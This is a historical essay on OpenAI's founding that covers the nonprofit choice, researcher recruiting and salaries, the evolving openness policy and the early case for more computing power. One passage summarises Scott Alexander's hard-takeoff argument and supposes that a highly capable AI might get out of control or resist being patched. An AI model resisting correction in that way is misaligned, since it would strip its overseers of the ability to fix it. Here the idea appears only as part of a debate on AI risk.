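On 20 November Altman promised to write the rule about dangerous technology, the only safeguard he had described in detail, into the bylaws. The bylaws the board adopted on 4 January 2016 contain no such rule, though they run to eleven pages and cover telephone meetings, waivers of notice and the repayment of directors' legal costs. The board had general authority over everything OpenAI did, so a majority could have forbidden a release, but no bylaw required anyone to ask the board first. Perhaps the lawyers started from a standard template and nobody went back to add the rule. It may still have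 gone into the employment contracts.

The bylaws also let the board choose its own directors, because the directors were the corporation's only members and only members could elect directors, remove them or change the bylaws. The board could have one to seven directors. On the 2017 form OpenAI listed three: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, who was also its president. It did not list Sutskever or the two outsiders Altman had planned to add.

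### The reasons the founders gave

Public ownership is the reason documented over the longest period. Altman raised it in his first email in May, made it more specific in June, and never withdrew it. It is also the reason that most clearly requires a nonprofit, because an ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. But Altman never explained how the world would exercise its ownership, except through a board that he and Musk would sit on.

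Altman's argument about incentives served to justify the pay scheme. A nonprofit cannot give its staff shares in itself, so any fortune they made had to come from elsewhere, and Altman presented this limitation as a benefit. He may have believed it, and the reasoning is sound within limits. But Musk rejected the scheme on 20 November, and two days later he made it an option in his own bonus plan.

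Control over dangerous releases mattered to Altman in both October and November, but each version of it was weaker than the one before, and the bylaws included no such control. If it had been a main reason for choosing a nonprofit, someone would probably have checked that the nonprofit form provided it.

Freedom from investors was the last reason to appear in the correspondence, though people now often give it as the obvious one. Musk's draft announcement of 8 December describes a laboratory "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and Altman added that without financial obligations the laboratory could concentrate on doing the most good. Both men were writing for the public and for the researchers they hoped to hire. In the private messages from June to November, neither complains that investors would corrupt the work.

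### Tax relief and binding future leaders

Tax does not come up in these emails, although the deduction for gifts to a nonprofit was worth a good deal to the donors. OpenAI applied for tax exemption only in September 2016. In a letter of 3 November 2016, the Internal Revenue Service confirmed that gifts to OpenAI were deductible and backdated the exemption to the day of incorporation. Because of the backdating, waiting cost the donors little, so the delay does not show that nobody cared about tax.

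Musk had a more specific reason to find a charity convenient. Most of the money he gave OpenAI went through a donor-advised fund that he had set up in July 2014. Donors to such a fund get a tax deduction when they contribute and later recommend where the money should go, but the fund can generally give it only to charities. Musk therefore could not have invested this money in a C corp, though he could have invested other money. Whether this influenced him is unknown. He and Altman never discussed it, which is not surprising, since rich people usually leave such matters to their advisers.

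Nobody wrote in 2015 that a nonprofit would bind OpenAI's future leaders, and this omission is harder to explain. A charity's assets are difficult to turn to private use, which would have been an excellent reason to choose one for people who expected to build something enormously valuable and did not fully trust themselves or their successors. Musk came closest in October, when he worried about funding something that went in the wrong direction, but he asked for a discussion of governance.

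In April 2026 Musk admitted in court that no contract governed his donations, and said he had relied on OpenAI's mission and charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He may well have assumed this at the time, since people seldom write down what they take for granted. But on 20 November 2015 he was willing to pair the nonprofit with an ordinary company, and he did not ask what would stop the company from ending up with everything of value.

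## The nonprofit as a way to recruit researchers, November 2015 to February 2016

By late November 2015 the founders had settled on a nonprofit, but they still had to persuade researchers to join. Google and Facebook could pay the best researchers several times as much, and a nonprofit has no shares of its own to offer. The founders therefore made the laboratory's purpose and legal form part of their pitch to recruits.

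### The "neutral group"

On 22 November Brockman emailed Musk an early draft of the launch announcement. In the email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that the message most needed to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", and added in brackets that this was probably the best way to "bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution".

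So neutrality was partly a recruiting strategy. Researchers at a neutral laboratory could collaborate with friends at all the competing companies without taking a side, as they would by joining Google. A nonprofit can claim to be neutral more convincingly than a start-up because it has no shareholders who want it to win. Brockman's email doesn't mention the legal form, so this connection is an inference.

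His job offers were more practical. The template he attached listed a salary of $175,000, and a separate letter promised 0.25% of each YC "batch", a group of start-ups that YC funds together, for which the researcher was present. The covering note dealt with health insurance, vacation and visas but did not mention the mission. Presumably Brockman had talked to candidates about it. Altman's blog post *Greg*, a tribute to Brockman, credits him with recruiting the founding team through careful research on candidates and persistent follow-ups.

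Musk answered that the announcement should appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits linked at the end. By 8 December his emphasis had changed. He told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and added, "Not sure Greg totally gets that." But Brockman had said much the same thing sixteen days earlier.

### The two drafts and the published text

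Musk sent Altman his version of the opening paragraphs at 9:29 a.m. on 8 December, and Altman sent back a rewrite at 10:34. OpenAI (2015) published the final text three days later under Brockman and Sutskever's names.

| | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial obligations | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | Same words as Musk | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
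| Why that helps | Nothing | "we can focus on the maximal positive human impact" | "we can better focus on a positive human impact" |
| Pay | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | Same words as Musk | Nothing; instead, "the work is difficult" |
| Structure | "we believe the goal and the structure are right" | Same words as Musk | Same words as Musk |

Altman's main addition was a reason for going without financial returns. The published text keeps a milder version of it and replaces "obligation" with "need". This seemingly small change makes the claim stronger, because a charity has no obligation to earn a return for anyone but does need money from somewhere.

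The change to the line about pay matters most for recruiting. In both drafts the founders admit that they will pay badly, say that they believe in the goal and the structure, and then hope that "this is what matters most to the best in the field". They are directly asking researchers to accept less money in exchange for a better cause and a better kind of organisation. The published version keeps the sentence about what matters most but drops the admission about low pay.

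None of the founders' published emails explains the edit. Someone may have thought that mentioning low pay would discourage recruits. Another possible reason is that the line was about to become less true, since Altman proposed a large raise for everyone on the morning of the launch.

"The structure" presumably means the nonprofit, since the announcement describes no other unusual feature. Musk called it "right" eighteen days after telling Altman that it didn't seem optimal. He may well have meant it, since he had proposed a pure nonprofit between the two statements, but he was writing to attract recruits.

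The founders also revised the sentence about who should have AI. Altman's draft said it should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", while the published text said it should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" appears in the copy posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and in the passage quoted a day later in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Neither draft contained this reservation about safety, and OpenAI's own page now omits it, reading only "as possible".

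At the time, the analyst Ben Thompson thought the announcement could be read as a recruiting advertisement, based on the sentence about "the best in the field", as Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*. She counted the nonprofit status and the promise of openness among the features designed to attract talent. She also mentioned a more ordinary attraction, access to data. Altman told her that OpenAI's researchers would have access to data from Tesla, and that he would try to get them data from YC's start-ups.

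### The counteroffers of 11 December

At 11:30 on the morning of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was going to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's largest conference, held that week. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

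Altman said he thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission" but that a raise would be "a good signal" that OpenAI would take care of them over time. The raise might have more than doubled a $175,000 salary, which suggests he wasn't sure the mission was enough. He probably thought it would get people to accept less than DeepMind would pay, but that there was a limit to how much less.

In the published exchange, Musk did not answer the question about pay. He asked whether Sutskever had come back with "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering. At 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Twenty minutes later Altman wrote that everyone felt great and was saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

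This is the most direct evidence in the emails that the recruits cared about the mission, but it is second-hand. Altman was describing the team's mood to his largest donor an hour before the announcement, and he had good reason to make it sound positive. Even if his account is accurate, the recruits were talking about doing the right thing, which doesn't show that they wanted a nonprofit.

The announcement was due out at 1:30, a day before the expected counteroffers. It named nine members of the founding team, which must have made it more embarrassing for any of them to back out, though nobody wrote that this was the plan. That afternoon Musk told the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had "right on our side". He called recruitment their most important consideration and advised them to look closely at brilliant people who had not finished their degrees,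 because it was better to have them join "before they achieve a breakthrough".

### What OpenAI paid

Brockman reported the results to Musk in an email on 21 February 2016. The day after the launch, OpenAI had raised each founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000, the bottom of Altman's range. In return it asked for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". Brockman did not say how many counteroffers DeepMind made.

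Members of the founding team also received 0.25% of YC stock. Newer recruits were offered a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in YC or SpaceX. The bonus depended on performance and could be zero or much more than $125,000. Brockman, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell, another founding member, were "special cases" whose pay is not in the email.

Brockman told Musk that a $125,000 bonus was equivalent to 0.12% of YC. Staff could not sell the stock for eight years, so OpenAI discounted its value by 20% for each year, which leaves 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Dividing $125,000 by that fraction gives about $745,000, which matches the "more like $750k" that Brockman expected the stock to be worth eventually.

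His method favoured the staff. Taking 20% off for each year is equivalent to requiring a 25% annual return, so staff got more stock for each dollar of bonus they gave up than they would have under the usual method. That method discounts at 20% by dividing by 1.2 for each year, which makes $125,000 today equivalent to only $537,000 in eight years. But the $750,000 depended on an estimate of what YC's start-ups would be worth in 2024. Brockman wrote that the number "sounds a lot more impressive, though obviously it's hard to value exactly".

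He also listed what rivals were paying or offering. The table compares those figures with OpenAI's cash pay, leaving out YC stock and assuming a new recruit earned the standard bonus. Brockman gives only first names for two members of the founding team, who must be John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

| Researcher | Rival's annual pay or offer | OpenAI's annual cash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
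| Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 | +$25,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, mostly stock (Google) | $275,000 | −$490,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it stock (Facebook) | $300,000 | −$500,000 |
| Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook) | $275,000 | −$975,000 |

The researchers gave up very different amounts of pay. Schulman thought he could easily have got DeepMind to offer $300,000, but even then he would have lost only $25,000 a year in cash, and he would also have had the YC stock. Zaremba apparently gave up close to a million dollars a year, although he had no letter confirming Facebook's verbal offer.

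The YC stock narrows the gap, but Brockman's February email doesn't make clear whether it was granted once or every year. If 0.12% was worth $125,000, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000. Zaremba would then have been about $3.6 million worse off over four years with a single grant, or about $2.9 million worse off with a grant every year. The November letter refers to a share of *each* batch, which suggests a repeated grant. But the founding team could also switch permanently to a $125,000 annual bonus, apparently in place of the stock, which would have been a good exchange for a single grant but a poor one for stock worth $260,000 a year. Brockman did not know whether anyone had chosen the bonus.

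He asked Musk what to do about Tulloch, who was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. One option was to keep the offer as it was and tell him to join only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut". Low pay would then have screened out people who did not care much about the mission, but also some who did care and needed more money for housing. Goodfellow, for example, said he was not primarily concerned with money but wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area.

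Musk had no interest in such a test. He replied "Let's go higher" in the email about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

OpenAI's tax return for 2016 shows that Sutskever received more than $1.9 million that year and Goodfellow more than $800,000, although Goodfellow started only in March (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). Both figures include signing bonuses. Their combined pay made up over a third of what OpenAI spent on pay and benefits for a staff of 52. On these numbers, Goodfellow took no pay cut in his first year, and he went back to Google after eleven months.

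Sutskever, by contrast, testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). That is roughly three times what OpenAI paid him in 2016, which fits his remark to Metz that he had refused "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted. He was still very well paid, but he gave up about $4 million in one year.

OpenAI's competitors could not rely on money alone to recruit researchers either. Brockman wrote that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash and that he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting. Higginbotham had heard that Apple struggled to recruit partly because it would not share its research. Brockman also described Alex Graves, one of the two scientists he most wanted, as "a DeepMind loyalist", so OpenAI was not the only laboratory to which researchers felt loyal.

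### Whether the form came before the recruits

The founders may have chosen a nonprofit because they wanted AI to benefit everyone, and then found that researchers liked it. Or they may have chosen it because they could not win a bidding war for researchers and needed something else to offer.

The dates favour the first reading, at least for Altman. He proposed a nonprofit on 25 May 2015, more than six months before Musk's draft of 8 December, the earliest surviving message that uses the structure to appeal to recruits. After suggesting the nonprofit, Altman added, "but the people working on it get startup-like compensation". The "but" suggests he saw the nonprofit as a drawback for recruits that he would have to make up for. In June he told Musk that Musk's public support would help with recruiting, but made no such claim for the foundation.

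The weakness of this argument is that Altman and Brockman did most of their recruiting between July and November, largely in conversations with no published record. Researchers may have told them early on that they would not leave Google for another company. Brockman wrote on his blog that Musk and Altman already had "a crisp vision" of a project to benefit humanity at that summer's dinner, before the recruiting began, but a company could have had the same purpose.

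Recruiting may also have been a reason to keep the nonprofit, even if it wasn't the original reason for choosing one. When Musk suggested a C corp on 20 November, the founding team already had their offers. Switching would have meant telling people who had probably agreed to join a nonprofit that the plan had changed, just as their current employers were trying to keep them.

The second reading fits Musk better, since he was using the nonprofit structure to promote the laboratory less than three weeks after he had recommended a C corp. But even for hiring alone, a nonprofit was not obviously the best choice, because it could not offer recruits shares in the laboratory itself. A public benefit corporation could have offered both a mission and shares. Nobody seems to have considered one in 2015, perhaps because shares in a laboratory with no product would have looked unattractive compared with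 Google's.

Todor Markov, a former employee, later took a more cynical view, but his court declaration is little help in establishing what the founders intended in 2015. In the declaration, reported by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had used its charter as "a smoke screen" to "attract and retain idealistic talent". OpenAI published that charter in 2018, and Markov was judging it by what the company did afterwards.

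Emails from the recruits would be better evidence, especially from those who declined. They could show whether anyone asked if the laboratory would be a nonprofit, and accepted or refused because of the answer. Sutskever's testimony suggests that a company with the same mission might have recruited him too. He told the court, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." But by then he held a stake worth about $7 billion in the for-profit business, so he had reason to play down the structure.

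It is also unclear whether the founders would have kept the nonprofit if it had prevented them from hiring the people they wanted. In February 2016 they came close to facing that choice over Tulloch and Goodfellow, whose employers were paying them largely in stock. But because Musk had pledged a billion dollars, they could offer more cash.

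## Openness and the early plan to reduce it, 2015–2018

In December 2015, OpenAI told recruits and the public that it would share its work. Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever privately told Musk that the laboratory should share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. A nonprofit does not have to publish its research, and companies can publish theirs, but people often treat openness and nonprofit status as a single promise. Musk did so in court when he called the opposite of Google "an open-source nonprofit".

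### The exchange of 2 January 2016

The exchange began with an email from Hassabis to Musk warning that OpenAI's approach might be "actually very dangerous". Hassabis relied on a blog post for most of the argument, which he thought made "some of the more obvious points" well, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later.

The post was *Should AI Be Open?*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after the launch in 2015. He was responding to an interview in which Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone".

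Alexander argues that open-source AI could let the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances. He imagines two scientists. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control, and is willing to test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the basic principles while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI immediately. This ends in disaster only if three things are true.

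Alexander's objection to OpenAI's openness depends on AI improving very suddenly. In this "hard takeoff", an AI as smart as a cow in January is far beyond any human by February. He points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but that people went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. He suspects that researchers need only a few principles to reach the level of a cow, and can then get the rest of the way by adding more simulated neurons. If progress is slow, many people will have AIs of similar strength and time to correct them, and Alexander accepts that OpenAI's approach makes most sense in that case. His evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks, because human brains changed little between spears and nuclear weapons, and most of that leap came from accumulated knowledge rather than a sudden rise in intelligence.

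Alexander's argument also assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Computers do what programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant. His example is Google Maps, which after years of work by excellent engineers still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google can fix that with a patch, but a much more capable AI might resist being patched. The assumption that safe AI is harder to build is his most plausible one, because careful testing takes time and anyone who skips it gets ahead, though it is uncertain by how much.

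Finally, the argument requires that someone careless be able to run what other people publish. Alexander hardly discusses this and only has Dr. Amoral put the plans in "his supercomputer". Hibbard replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If he was right, a reckless individual could not do much with OpenAI's papers, though a reckless government or large company could.

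Alexander also doubts that openness would prevent much harm. If AI makes its owner powerful slowly, he thinks the government will notice and step in, as it did when it threatened to break up Microsoft. If AI can make someone strong enough to defeat an army before the government can react, giving everyone the research also gives it to villains. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover a company that gains power gradually and legally until the government depends on it. It also assumes that the government is not itself the danger.

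He ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

### Sutskever's reply

Sutskever answered at 9:06 that morning, less than an hour after Musk forwarded the email. He restated the argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He added the condition about hardware, which makes the argument more realistic but also leaves fewer people to worry about. In 2016 hardly anyone had overwhelming hardware except governments and a few large companies, including Google.

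He didn't dispute any of this. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for now, and perhaps for some years, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

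The plan to become less open as AI got closer would work only if OpenAI could tell how close AI was, a problem neither man raised. In a hard takeoff, OpenAI would get very little warning, and it could not take back what it had already published. Sutskever had offered the plan as the answer to a hard takeoff, but it works best if AI develops slowly. OpenAI could have dealt with this by deciding early what it would stop publishing and when, but Sutskever did not suggest a threshold.

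Sutskever's interpretation of "Open" also makes the choice of a nonprofit more important. Anyone with enough computers can use the work of a laboratory that publishes everything, whoever owns the laboratory, but if it keeps the science and promises to share the benefits, everyone else has to trust it to do so. A nonprofit is easier to trust than a company because it has no shareholders with a claim on the benefits. Sutskever did not make this argument, but it may be the best one for the nonprofit to come out of the exchange.

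Musk's "Yup" may have meant that he agreed with all of the email or only with its general drift. But he also accepted limits on openness at other times. In June 2015 Altman had proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", in the long email to which Musk replied "Agree on all". In March 2016 Musk approved a similar statement from Brockman. He answered each message in a few words and may have read them quickly, but it is hard to believe that he expected OpenAI to publish everything forever.

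### What the public and the authorities heard

OpenAI and its founders described the policy differently to different audiences. In the table, "stated" means they said openly that they might hold work back, "hinted" means they qualified the promise of openness without explaining why, and "hidden" means a reader would have had no reason to expect an exception.

| Date | Statement | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
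| 8 December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | Hinted |
| 11 December 2015 | Launch announcement | Hinted |
| December 2015 | Altman's interview with Levy | Hidden |
| 21 March 2016 | Brockman's text for Wired | Stated |
| September 2016 | Application for tax exemption | Hidden |
| August 2017 | Registration with California | Hidden |
| About 2017 | Mission page on OpenAI's website | Stated |
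| April 2018 | Charter | Stated |

The certificate says that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". From the words "seek to" and "when applicable", a close reader would see that OpenAI did not have to release everything, but would not learn that danger might be the reason for withholding something. The amended purpose of April 2020, about AGI benefiting all of humanity, is close to what Sutskever had said "Open" meant.

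The founders toned down the launch announcement before publishing it. In their drafts, Musk and Altman had both written about disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible". In the final text, OpenAI said it would share any patents with the world, but researchers would only be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", not required to. The word "safely", which Conn preserved in her launch-day copy, also hinted at limits on openness.

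Altman's promise to Levy had no such qualification. He had told Musk six months earlier that some work might not be open-sourced, and in November he had wanted dangerous releases to require the board's approval, so he knew of an exception and left it out. He may have been speaking loosely in the interview. But Alexander read and attacked this version, and a fuller answer would have met part of his objection.

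Brockman was more careful in the answers he planned to give a fact-checker from Wired, which he showed Musk on 21 March 2016. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits" of its research. Sutskever had taken the same position in January, apart from his remark about recruitment, but Brockman was writing for a magazine. Brockman had already shown flexibility in public in January, when he said that OpenAI's only fixed goal was its mission and that "everything else is a tactic". One of OpenAI's researchers told an interviewer that the laboratory was "not obligated to share everything" and that its name was in that sense "a misnomer".

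OpenAI gave the Internal Revenue Service a simpler account in its application for tax exemption. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI wrote that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission". It said it would release its software under open-source licences and make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", and that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products. The quoted passages contain no exception for dangerous technology.

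Under US tax regulations, one way for a research organisation to show that it serves the public interest is to make its results available to everyone on a nondiscriminatory basis, and OpenAI used almost the same words. The nonprofit form therefore gave OpenAI a legal reason to promise openness, regardless of how much openness had influenced the founders' choice of a nonprofit.

Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the news agency behind the ABC News story that the application looked typical. He said it was fine for OpenAI's structure to change later, since nothing showed that the founders had the later structure in mind in 2016. That is a reasonable defence of the for-profit arm, but a weaker defence of sharing less, because Sutskever had told the other three in January 2016 that OpenAI would eventually do so.

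OpenAI still left out the reservation in August 2017, when it told California's Attorney General that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". It used nearly the same sentence in its federal tax return for 2016, whose text Siviq reproduces. Yet at roughly the same time, OpenAI wrote on its website's mission page that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns", and promised not to keep information private "for private benefit". The page is undated, but it gives a full-time staff of 60, close to the 55 people Sutskever counted in July 2017.

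The reservation was missing from the documents in which a promise of openness helped OpenAI look like a charity. The omission was probably not meant to deceive the authorities, since any official could have read the reservation on the website.

In April 2018 OpenAI stated the plan plainly in its Charter, a public list of principles. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that it would share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. Altman had sent Musk a draft on 2 April, and Musk had replied, "Sounds fine." Later that month OpenAI's Jack Clark testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives and ended his written testimony with the Charter, including the statement about publishing less (Clark 2018).

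### Whether openness was a pretext

In his first lawsuit, Musk alleged that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology (Rai, 2024). OpenAI answered with the "Yup" email, arguing that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the main text of its reply, OpenAI cut off Sutskever's sentence just before the words about recruitment.

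Journalists found those words anyway, because OpenAI had released the whole email. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI's openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". Sutskever's email supports this, as recruitment is the only reason he gives for sharing everything. It was a sensible reason, since Apple was struggling to hire researchers partly because of its secrecy.

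An email that Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018 gives the charge some further support. "We don't encourage paper writing," he wrote, according to OpenAI's copy, although the launch announcement had promised to strongly encourage publishing. He also wrote that OpenAI needed to "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good to researchers, and to keep others "honest and open" by example. But Brockman had a reason to play down papers. Musk had just forwarded figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, and Brockman was explaining why OpenAI, which could also publish code and blog posts, should not be judged by its papers.

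Google, whose dominance the founders feared, was publishing more at that conference than anyone else, which suggests that openness did not require a nonprofit.

There is little sign that the founders used openness as a pretext, which would mean they disbelieved their public argument that wide access would keep power from concentrating. In June 2015, months before OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk privately that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. The policy could have been sincere even if it also attracted recruits. Brockman also described its limits to Wired less than three months after Sutskever's email, which he probably would not have done if the founders had wanted to conceal them.

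OpenAI had a policy of openness with limits, which it declared to some people and not to others. Researchers who joined because they wanted to publish freely have the best reason to complain, because Sutskever recommended openness as a way to attract them while expecting to reduce it later. Those who read the Wired text or the mission page could have known about the limits, but the founders' emails do not show what candidates heard in interviews.

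### Karpathy's argument that openness helped Google

By 2017 Musk had begun to worry about who else might get hold of OpenAI's work. On 21 July he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." This worry was odd given that OpenAI intended to give its research away, and it suggests that he already expected the laboratory to have something worth stealing.

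Karpathy, by then at Tesla, made a fuller argument in an email to Musk late on 31 January 2018. The email was mainly about how OpenAI could find enough money. He thought that progress in AI came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure. Anyone could re-implement a published algorithm almost at once, but it was of little use without the scale to run it. Google had that scale and OpenAI did not, so by continuing to do open research, OpenAI might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

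Alexander had worried that open research would help the most careless developer, while Karpathy thought it would help the richest. Karpathy's objection was more damaging for the founders because they had started OpenAI largely as a counterweight to Google, and if he was right, every paper OpenAI published made Google a little stronger. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman the next morning, calling him "exactly right".

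Karpathy's argument about who can exploit a discovery fastest is persuasive, but he left out what OpenAI gained from other people's openness. In 2017 Google researchers had published the transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT language models. OpenAI, the smaller laboratory, copied the larger one and arguably made better use of the idea. If every laboratory had followed Karpathy's advice, OpenAI might have lost more than Google.

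His reason for secrecy also differed from the one OpenAI gave the public. The Charter, published ten weeks later, mentioned safety and security as reasons but not competition.

### What OpenAI withheld later

OpenAI first held back a major system in February 2019, when it released only the smallest of four versions of its language model GPT-2. It also withheld the training data and training code. It said that people might use the larger versions to generate abusive or misleading text, which was the kind of case Brockman had described to Wired. OpenAI released the largest version that November.

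When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the methods used to build it, citing the competitive landscape as well as safety. It had given safety as a reason for withholding information years earlier. But it had also once promised not to keep information secret for private benefit, and competition was closer to a private benefit than safety was. OpenAI could reply that it needed revenue to pursue its mission, though nearly any company with a mission could make the same argument.

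In 2024 OpenAI said that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of ChatGPT every day, and cited it as one of the ways it was making its technology widely available. That fits Sutskever's idea of sharing the benefits of AI without sharing the science. Altman has since moved back a little towards openness. He hinted at open-source models in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* in 2025, and that August OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run.

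In 2026 OpenAI's most capable models remain closed, and customers can use them only through the company and its partners. OpenAI has also loosened its written commitments. Index.vn reported that when the company updated its guiding principles in April, it replaced much of the Charter's "we will" and "we commit" with suggestions for the whole industry. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax returns six times in nine filings, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety, though OpenAI's website still does.

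## Why the founders came to want a for-profit, December 2016 to September 2017

Musk appears to have been the first founder to write that the nonprofit might have been a mistake. In an email to colleagues at Neuralink in December 2016, a year after the launch, he worried that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" with DeepMind (Exhibit 559 in The Verge's list). The one reason he gave for blaming the legal form was that the sense of urgency "is not as high."

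He did not mention money. He was presumably thinking of incentives, as when he objected to YC stock in November 2015, or of the pressure on a company that will go bankrupt unless it produces something. But by Musk's account DeepMind's researchers were moving very fast, even though they worked for Google, whose share price depended mostly on advertising. OpenAI's slower pace may have had more to do with its resources, or with one co-chair's lack of time for it.

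The News International's *The email that can sink Musk's case against OpenAI* treats the email as highly damaging to Musk's lawsuit. The email shows that his commitment to a nonprofit was weak by then. But he wrote "might", he proposed no alternative, and there is no sign that he told his co-founders of his doubts until the following July.

### Sutskever's case for bigger computers

Brockman and Sutskever came to doubt the nonprofit because of what computers would cost. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that big clusters of computers mattered less than people with ideas. By the summer of 2017 he had largely changed his mind, partly because of OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI was training a program to play it, starting with a simpler one-on-one version.

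Sutskever set out the argument on 12 June 2017, in an update to Musk that OpenAI later published. A laboratory can use its computers to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and he thought the big, fast experiments accounted for 95% of progress. Until recently, nobody could speed up a single experiment much by buying more machines. Google could run more experiments than a university, but each took just as long, so "an academic lab could compete with Google".

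Several research groups had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training neural networks. An experiment a hundred times too big for one machine now took about as long as a small one. A laboratory therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months to be able to carry out its projects "even in theory". Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

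Sutskever went further on 12 July, in an email headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training takes longer, researchers struggle to keep the experiment in their heads, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits what anyone can discover, much as the size of a particle accelerator limits what physicists can. OpenAI had 600 GPUs. He estimated that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 and that Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had around 100,000.

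He still thought several key ideas were missing, including how to build curious systems and how to get a system to use what it learns about one thing to understand another. But he now expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware. His evidence was that neural networks, an old idea, had started working when computers became fast enough. That is only one example, and faster computers might not lead to solutions for the remaining problems. Some of his forecasts were also much too confident, including one that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. He was right about the demand for computing, though. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

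This change of mind weakened the case for a nonprofit. A charitable mission helped OpenAI hire people with ideas, whom Sutskever had earlier considered the scarce resource, but it was much less help in buying computers.

### Whether donors could have paid

Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in capital spending and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Musk typically gave $5 million a quarter, which was roughly enough to cover this, though his donations also had to pay for salaries. Hardware would be harder to fund in the long run. Sutskever wrote that spending on it would have to grow exponentially, but that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

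| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending to reach 5,000 GPUs (July 2017 estimate) | Up to $12 million |
| Donations received, 2016–2020 | About $135 million |
| Budget for 2018 (November 2017 estimate) | Up to $150 million |
| Funding commitment announced in December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Hardware for AGI (July 2017 estimate) | Under $10 billion |

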